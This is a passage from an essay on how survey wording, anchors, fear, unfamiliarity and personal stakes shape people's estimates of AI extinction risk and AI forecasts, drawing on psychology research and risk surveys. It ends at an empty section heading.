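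Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that people reason better about counts. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper gives some support for the second point. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake. Researchers can't easily reword the extinction question as a count, because there is only one human species.

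A detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe can seem more likely than "AI causes a catastrophe", although every added detail makes it less likely. A reader may still be right to become more concerned after reading the scenario, because it may reveal a route to disaster they had missed. In the same way, someone who hadn't considered that earthquakes can cause floods should raise their estimate for floods when reminded of it. But a reader who gives the scenario a 10% chance has to give AI catastrophe in general at least 10%.

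Details can also make an outcome seem less likely if they come with numbers. Earlier research found that people lower their estimate of an outcome after learning the probability of every separate path to it. Five mutually exclusive paths with a 6% chance each add up to 30%, but a reader may mainly remember the small numbers. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low estimates had produced much of the effect. Readers' estimates of AI risk may therefore depend on whether a report tells a story or lists probabilities.

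### What people mean by 50%

Some people who have no sense of how likely an event is answer 50%. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) investigated surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, in which far more people had answered 50% than the other answers would suggest. People who thought aloud while answering used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a numerical probability. The excess of 50s disappeared when the researchers showed people a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

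In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they had no idea or nobody could know. The estimates of people who said this were also less closely related to their actual health.

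In a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about illness and death. They randomly assigned each person either a blank box for a number from 0 to 100 or one of two visual scales to click on. With the blank box, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% with either scale. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the scales recorded two decimal places and few people can click on exactly 50.00. After rounding to whole numbers, the share was 32% with the box and 15% with the plain scale. Answers on the scales predicted people's health and behaviour at least as well as answers in the box.

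Giving people a probability scale doesn't give them knowledge they lacked. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) compared the spread of answers with and without a scale. The results suggested that people who would have written 50 in a box chose numbers from anywhere on the scale. This makes their ignorance harder to detect, because an answer like 37% looks like an estimate.

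Bruine de Bruin and Carman found no systematic effect of the scale on the average answer, but their questions were mostly about common events such as catching flu. For a rare threat, a few answers of 50% can greatly raise the average. If 90 people say 1% and ten say 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Surveys about AI usually report medians for this reason, although the median also rises if enough people say 50%. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%.

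A median of exactly 50% is especially hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded, and the median rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, and 93% already thought AI risk should be a global priority, so many may well have had a considered view. But the first median would also have been 50% if a quarter of them had given a high probability, a quarter a low one, and the rest had answered 50% to mean "I don't know".

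### Spreading probability over the options

Someone who answers 50% has in effect divided the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" and given each half the probability. When there are more options, people also tend to divide probability evenly among them. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first brings to mind two possibilities and the second brings to mind seven days. The median answer was about 30% to the first question and about 15% to the second.

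Fox and Rottenstreich explained the result as a compromise between an even split and whatever the person knows. In terms of odds,

judged odds = (odds from an even split)^(1 − w) × (odds from the evidence)^w

where w is the weight on the evidence, from 0 for someone who only splits evenly to 1 for someone who ignores the split. Suppose a person has no reason to think Sunday special, so the evidence gives odds of 1 to 6, and w is one half. With seven days in mind, the even split gives the same odds and the answer is 1/7, or 14%. With two possibilities in mind, the even split gives odds of 1 to 1. The judged odds are then the square root of 1/6, which is a probability of 29%.

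People also tend to underestimate whatever a list of options leaves out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Based on the first group's answers, they should have assigned 47% to this category, but they assigned only 14%. People answering a survey that names nuclear war, pandemics and AI will probably neglect threats it doesn't name, and if the survey omits AI, few will leave enough room for it under "other". Their estimates therefore depend partly on which threats the researcher chose to list.

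### Five per cent and one in 15 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the United States and Britain, to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by recruiting superforecasters and experts.

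The institute went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked the graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Median probability by 2100 | Graduates, as a percentage | Graduates, as 1 in X | Superforecasters, as a percentage | Experts, as a percentage |
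|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The estimated chance of extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI alone fell by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that relied on the higher estimate would treat AI as an emergency, but if it relied on the lower one, it might reasonably spend more on road safety than on AI.

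The two sets of answers are similar in relative terms. The median for AI is 40% of the median for all causes in the first set and 50% in the second. The graduates may have had a fairly stable idea that AI was a large part of the danger, but no stable idea of how large the danger was.

### Anchors, number formats and vague beliefs

The examples could have worked as anchors, numbers that pull a person's estimate towards them. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. The examples of lightning deaths and newborns becoming president might have pulled the graduates' estimates towards tiny probabilities in the same way.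 When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

The change from percentages to "1 in X" could also have lowered the estimates by itself. People rarely type decimals into a percentage box. On the first question in the Dutch survey, about the next day's clouds, only two of the roughly 1,800 people with a blank box entered a decimal. Someone who rounds to whole numbers can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, and 1% is 300,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million. With "1 in X", a person can make a risk smaller by typing more zeros, and "one in a million" is a common phrase for something that won't happen.

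Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the graduates wrote very small percentages when they thought an event was nearly impossible. In the first survey, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Their later figure of 1 in 30 million was 300 times lower, even though it covered the whole period up to 2100. Extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2100, so the two figures break the same rule as the estimates from Istanbul.

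Persoskie and Downs (2015) tested number formats and examples together in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates. Showing them the probabilities of other risks did not weaken that effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. The format and the examples therefore probably both lowered the graduates' estimates, but the institute changed them at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

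A proper test would vary the question format and the examples separately. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed giving some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others a "1 in X" question with only common examples, such as a die landing on five. A third group should answer the original question again, unchanged. People who say 5% and then see a list of rare events may guess that the researchers thought their answer was too high.

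Anchors and formats can move an estimate this far only if the belief behind it is vague. Someone who knows a coin is fair will put the chance of heads at 50%, 1 in 2 or 500 in 1,000, whatever examples they see first. But a person who believes only that extinction is "very unlikely" has to find a number that sounds right. In a percentage box that might be 2%, and on a list of rare events it might be the last entry. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

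The graduates' other answers also suggest that their beliefs were vague. Bridget Williams and the institute report that the median graduate expected humanity to die out in the year 2500 and nine billion more people to be born. About 130 million people are born each year, so nine billion births would take only about 70 years. The date also conflicts with the answers in the other format, because a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 would put the median date of extinction about 800 million years away if the yearly risk were constant. One commenter on Williams's post suggested that people had imagined an extinction scenario and answered with the year they guessed for it, which would be another case of attribute substitution.

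Neither of the graduates' figures is a good guide to the danger. The examples probably make people more accurate about lightning, since people without examples tend to overestimate rare causes of death, and researchers have records of lightning deaths to compare estimates against. But a list of rare events also suggests that extinction belongs among them, and the survey is meant to find out whether it does. A chance of 1 in 30 million is also an extremely confident claim about a technology that doesn't yet exist.

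### Whether experts do the same

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or AI experts. An institute employee, commenting on its announcement, expected the question to affect them less, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would change the debate completely.

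Some evidence supports the employee's view. Superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were able to use tiny numbers even when asked for a percentage. During the months of discussion, the AI experts' median for 2100 fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. These changes are small compared with a factor of 600,000, though the participants answered in the same format throughout.

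But experts have shown the other effects too. The analysts in Istanbul forecast for a living, and experienced mechanics also neglected the causes missing from the car diagram. Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who knew more about a subject were less inclined to spread probability evenly, but leading experts in decision analysis still did it.

The tournament's background notes may also have anchored the forecasters. The notes listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%, and the experts' final estimate was close to that, at 3%. But the superforecasters had the same notes and ended up at 0.38%, so anchoring can't explain the difference between the groups unless it affected one much more than the other.

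Experts' worry can also mislead other people about how likely the experts think a threat is. In October 2005, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked public-health experts and technology experts for the probability that the H5N1 bird flu virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public-health experts put it at around 10%, while the technology experts generally gave much higher figures, he reports in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. Fischhoff thinks the technology experts had probably seen how worried the public-health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic is enough to cause strong concern, so other people can't tell from an expert's concern whether the expert's figure is 10% or 60%. Nor can they infer an AI researcher's estimate from a call for urgent action.

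Researchers can test ways of asking about small probabilities on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Karger described one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others among the first few hundred people. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe a promising two-step method. People first answer on a scale from 0 to 100%, and only those who choose a point below 1% then see a magnified version of that range. Critics said an earlier design, which showed everyone the magnified range, pushed people towards low answers. With the two-step method, answers about rare events predicted people's attitudes and behaviour better than before.

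### One guess about AI

Nadia, a hypothetical graphic designer, is filling out a survey about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She remembers a film about killer robots and a news story about AI solving famous problems in mathematics. The film makes extinction easy to imagine, but it also feels like fiction, and she settles on "possible but unlikely". She hasn't thought about what an AI would need to do to kill everyone, or about slower routes to extinction that she hasn't seen in a film.

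Suppose that what she knows about AI would, by itself, suggest a probability of 1%, and that she gives it half the weight in Fox and Rottenstreich's formula. The survey question is only whether extinction will happen, so she starts from even odds and ends up at about 9%. If AI had been listed as one of ten possible futures for humanity, her answer would have been about 3%. On a day when she felt she knew nothing about AI, she might have just written 50%.

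A month later the researchers send her the list of rare events. She thinks the end of humanity must be much less likely than one person being killed by lightning, so she enters 1 in 10 million. She has learned nothing new about AI, and she doesn't feel that she has changed her mind, because both 9% and 1 in 10 million meant "unlikely" to her. If the survey had asked for a year instead, the wording would have affected her answer, as it did for the researchers who estimated when HLMI would arrive.

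The researchers could learn more by asking Nadia for comparisons. She may be sure, in both formats, that extinction from AI is less likely than nuclear war and more likely than an asteroid strike. They could also ask whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a coin landing heads several times in a row, starting half the respondents with long runs and half with short ones in case the first run anchors their answers too. Nadia might say that it is less likely than four heads in a row (1 in 16) and more likely than twenty (about 1 in a million), but that she can't judge anything in between. That range is much less convenient for an analyst than 9%, but it is closer to what she believes.

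## How fear and unfamiliarity affect judgement

Nadia was calm when she filled in her survey. A frightened person might give a high number to express fear, and someone who can't take dangerous machines seriously might give a low one to dismiss the idea. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions to older technologies, such as nuclear power. Their work suggests that unfamiliarity can make people more or less worried about a hazard.

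### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein started asking people to rate hazards on many scales, an approach known as the psychometric method. The scales included how new each hazard was, whether people took the risk voluntarily, how much control they had over it and whether it could kill many people at once.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that uses the overlap to summarise many scales in a few scores. With two factors, and with each rating measured from the average for its scale,

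rating of hazard i on scale j ≈ aⱼ × Dᵢ + bⱼ × Uᵢ

where D and U are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a and b show how closely the scale follows each factor.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes how 81 hazards scored on two factors derived from 18 rating scales. Hazards scored high on the first factor, dread, if people saw them as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in how they distributed risks and benefits. The second factor, the unknown, measured how far people saw hazards as new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Among 30 hazards, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose ratings followed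 yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th and put cars first.

The two factors are worse at explaining one person's ratings, where they account for only around a fifth of the variation. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that Slovic's results come from averages over many people, which hide most of the disagreement.

How AI rates on these factors depends on what people have in mind, so two people who rate it differently may be rating different things. A machine that could end humanity would score near the maximum for dread, while a chatbot that helps with homework is familiar and voluntary, more like a bicycle. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), based on a national sample of US adults, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, which would put it near nuclear power. However, the study assumed this on the basis of theory and did not draw it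 from respondents' answers.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which applies the psychometric method to AI, explains that researchers use ratings partly because probabilities and consequences are hard to model accurately. But a rating of "very risky" doesn't show whether the respondent thinks a disaster is likely or only thinks it would be terrible.

Unfamiliarity also affects how people interpret accidents. Slovic pointed out that a train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of trains, because people think they understand trains. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but many people took it as a sign that the operators didn't understand their reactors. A serious AI accident could likewise change opinion far more than a train crash that killed as many people. That reaction would be reasonable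 if the accident exposed a fault that other AI systems share.

### Liking a technology

Psychologists use the word "affect" for a quick feeling that something is good or bad. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use this feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology. If they like it, they think it is useful and safe, and if they dislike it, they think it is useless and dangerous. In reality, riskier technologies probably tend to be more useful, since societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless.

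In a test of the idea, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text described only risks or only benefits, and presented them as either high or low. One text, for instance, praised nuclear power for reducing the need for imported oil and didn't mention safety. Students who considered only the information in it had no reason to change their ratings of the risk.

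Many students changed their ratings anyway. Praising the benefits lowered the average judged risk of all three technologies. Information about risk also changed judgements of benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

This was only a tendency. The texts moved the rating they addressed, risk or benefit, in the intended direction in half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. Telling students that the benefits were low raised the average judged risk only for natural gas.

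In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same overall pattern, except that information about low benefits did not change judged risk. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. A participant might instead reason, for example, that an industry with careful safety inspectors is probably well run in other ways.

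In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. Some had as long as they liked, and others had about five seconds for each rating. For a typical hazard, the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. People in a hurry have less time to reason, so the stronger correlation suggests that students relied on a quick feeling, though the sample was small.

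The affect heuristic could be especially misleading about AI, because the same abilities may produce both the benefits and the danger. A system that can design new medicines may also be able to design new poisons. Someone who reads about the medicines and feels better about AI may lower their estimate of the risk, even though the news is evidence that AI has become more powerful.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that academic AI experts see less risk in AI than the public does and think it is more useful. The affect heuristic would produce this difference if experts liked AI more. Experts' greater knowledge of AI could also produce it, and ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

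### Prices for an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that strong feelings make people less sensitive to differences in probability, unless the change makes an outcome impossible or certain. In one experiment, some people imagined a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined a chance of losing $20. Both groups said how much they would pay to avoid the risk. Sunstein (2002) gives the median prices in *Probability Neglect*.

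| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance | Price divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | $100 and $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | $700 and $10 |

If people valued each outcome in proportion to its probability, the two figures for each outcome in the last column would be equal. They differ by a factor of about 5.5 for the money and about 69 for the shock. Sunstein calls this insensitivity to probability "probability neglect". Different people saw the 1% and 99% versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Nobody actually faced a shock.

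Sunstein also describes studies in which people waited for real electric shocks. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting one made no difference. In another study, people offered less for investments that were more likely to lose money, yet said they were about equally worried whatever the odds. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue more generally that emotional reactions to risks often differ from considered judgements, so a person can believe that a risk is small and still be very worried about it.

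It is less clear that strong feelings make people neglect probability more. Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chosen prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records no other replication of the paper, and this one didn't include the shock experiment.

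Sunstein tested a more realistic danger by asking 83 law students in Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 increased the average answer from $71 to $194. When the question described the cancer in gruesome detail, the same increase in risk raised the average from $133 to $241. The tenfold increase in risk multiplied the average by 2.7 without the details and by 1.8 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a larger difference at Harvard, where the multiples were about 4 and 1.2, but some of the groups had fewer than 20 people. These results are good evidence that people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities, but only weak evidence that fear makes them less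 sensitive.

Anger may have a similar effect. In one set of studies, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste that a company had brought into their area than by an equal risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Making the risk 4,000 times greater raised people's sense of threat by about the same amount. Many people may be similarly angry at AI companies because they never agreed to the risk. Their complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't make a disaster more likely.

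### When unfamiliarity lowers concern

There has been no AI catastrophe for people to remember. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list, 17% had chosen AI. Seeing AI on the list probably reminded some people of it and may have reassured others that it was not a silly answer.

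Personal memory can't be the whole explanation, since 25% named asteroids and other cosmic events, and no living person has seen one cause mass deaths. But people have heard what happened to the dinosaurs, and an asteroid strike is easy to picture.

Years of uneventful experience can also make a rare danger seem less likely. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who learned from experience tended to choose as if they were less likely. This was partly because the second group typically made only about 15 draws, or about seven from each of two options. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time.

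Most people know AI as a useful and sometimes annoying program. Their experience is evidence about existing systems, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones, which might behave differently. If AI becomes dangerous only once it can outwit the people supervising it, the years before that would look safe whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Distance in time probably lowers concern too. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, participants worried more about immediate harms from AI, such as discrimination and lost jobs, than about future threats to humanity. Reading apocalyptic warnings did not distract them from the immediate harms, the University of Zurich reports. Someone who hears that experts expect AGI in 2050 may feel no urgency, even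 though the same experts think it could come much sooner.

People also tend to treat a risk below some threshold as zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. A 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe may also sound too small to matter, but if it stayed constant from 2027 to 2100, the total chance would be about 7%.

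### Comparing and explaining

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that the dislike of unknown odds suggested by Ellsberg's urn depends heavily on comparison with known odds. They asked students how much they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Students who priced both bets offered about $24 for the first and $15 for the second. Students who saw only one of the bets offered about $18 for either.

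People become reluctant to bet when a better-known option or a better-informed person reminds them how little they know. Fox and Tversky called this comparative ignorance. In later experiments by Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin, removing the comparison reduced the dislike of unknown odds but didn't eliminate it.

A dislike of unknown odds could make people more or less cautious about AI. An official dividing a safety budget between AI and floods may favour flood protection, because engineers have records of past floods and can estimate what a flood wall will achieve. But when the choice is between building a much more powerful AI and keeping present systems, the new AI is the option with unknown odds. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might therefore oppose both spending on AI safety and building more powerful AI.

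People may also fail to notice how little they know. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because many found they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films.

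Someone who is sure that AI will destroy humanity could write down each step, including how the AI gets resources and why nobody stops it. Someone who is sure that people will stay in control could write down who would notice a problem and how those people would shut the system down. Both would probably become less confident in their understanding, but they wouldn't necessarily need to change their probabilities. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't explain how the grandmaster will win but still has good reason to expect to lose.

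### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied how people respond to hearing someone else explain the danger. At their event in March 2026, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven probability ranges for extinction or severe disempowerment, said how confident they were and rated whether reducing the risk should be a global priority.

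About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people across the two surveys. The mean probability, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because it is a move of just one range, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

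| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments.) The figures for experts reflect changes by only two people.

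The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among those who had known only a little beforehand. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

One would expect this pattern if newcomers learned something and better-informed people had already taken the arguments into account. Newcomers may also have been easier to persuade, whether or not the arguments were good. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention earlier research in which discussing an unlikely risk made people more concerned even when most of the discussion was reassuring. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group that heard a different speaker. It would also have been useful to ask people to explain the threat in their own words before they rated their confidence, as Rozenblit and Keil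 did with zips.

The audience chose to attend, so they were not typical of the public. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. People who left early or lost interest may not have answered the second survey. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of new arguments could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

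### Whether concern follows knowledge

Before the Harvard event, people who knew a lot about the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. But well-informed people who found the arguments unconvincing had less reason to come, so knowledge may still affect concern.

Polls of the general public avoid this problem, but they rarely test what people know. In August 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. Among those who had heard a lot about AI, the share rose from 31% to 47%. The people who had heard the most were slightly less concerned than average in both polls, even though concern rose as more people heard about AI.

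People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and how AI affects daily life is a separate question from whether it could cause extinction. In the 2024 British survey by Rethink Priorities, people with more education were more likely to name nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, but not clearly more likely to name AI. However, education doesn't measure knowledge about AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky people think AI is, but finds little systematic research on how those perceptions form.

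Measured concern also depends on how the question is asked. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The US figure is compatible with the 9% of British adults who named AI without prompting, because it takes less concern to agree with a statement than to think of the threat oneself.

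### What fear gets right

Slovic and his colleagues asked laypeople to estimate how many deaths each of 30 hazards causes in an average year. Nuclear power got the lowest estimate, though the same people had ranked it as the riskiest. They feared how many people could die in a disastrous year, a real possibility that an estimate for an average year leaves out.

The expected number of deaths from a hazard is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 10% chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people means 100 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of human extinction, which would kill eight billion, means 80 million. Someone who overestimates the probability of extinction tenfold is still right that extinction is the greater danger in this example.

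Feelings do not grow in proportion to very large numbers, however. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People who fear extinction may therefore underestimate how much worse it would be than a disaster that kills a million people, even if they overestimate its probability.

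## How personal stakes affect forecasts

Many people who forecast AI have a personal stake in the answer. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing wants it to arrive within their lifetime, and an employee with shares in an AI company gets richer when investors expect rapid progress. Researchers and professors who have spent ten years warning about AGI or calling it hype will look foolish if they turn out to be wrong. Most forecasters also have friends and colleagues who treat one answer as normal and expect an explanation for any other. The same person can have several of these stakes, and they can favour different forecasts.

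A personal stake can lead a forecaster to publish a date they don't believe, or it can change what they believe. Psychologists call the second process motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. People who do it are sincere, so asking them whether they believe their forecasts won't reveal the bias.

### Just inside a lifetime

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected the technology fairly soon. For a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she looked for everyone who had publicly predicted such copying and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote in a book that the two matched for every one of them.

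In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this pattern into the Maes-Garreau law. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had seen the same hope attached to other technologies. In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

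The original evidence is thin. Maes never wrote up her talk or kept the data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. Even with that generous assumption, the share was not a majority. A thirty-year-old who lives to 100 has seventy years left, so a forecast can easily fall within that span without wishful thinking.

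Maes's stricter version is that people predict a date near the end of their own lives. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation between age and the predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a later version of the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. Age therefore accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions.

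Armstrong and Sotala had already compared 55 of the predictions with the predictors' expected lifespans. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after, 17% would have fallen within that ten-year range.

If the motive is fear of death, though, human-level AI may be the wrong technology to test. AI Impacts points out that an AI as clever as a person wouldn't directly save anyone's life, while copying minds or a singularity might. The law could therefore hold for those technologies but not for human-level AI. Nobody seems to have checked this on a proper sample, and a single case is easy to interpret as evidence for or against the law. Kurzweil, for example, was born in 1948, and when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, an American man of his age could expect to live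 to about 80. He predicts human-level AI in 2029, the year he turns 81, which fits the law almost perfectly. He predicts the Singularity in 2045, the year he turns 97, which fits only if medicine improves as fast as he hopes.

Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine within their lifetimes. If he is right, predicted dates for disasters should cluster there as well, whereas wishful thinking would produce the cluster only for welcome events.

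Hope is a poor explanation for some of the earliest dates in the current debate. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate research within about a year, and in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* the AI kills nearly everyone. AI Impacts proposes testing more generally whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. But someone who fears AI can still have a stake in an early date, because a person known for a warning gains respect when it starts to come true.

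### Litigants with the same papers

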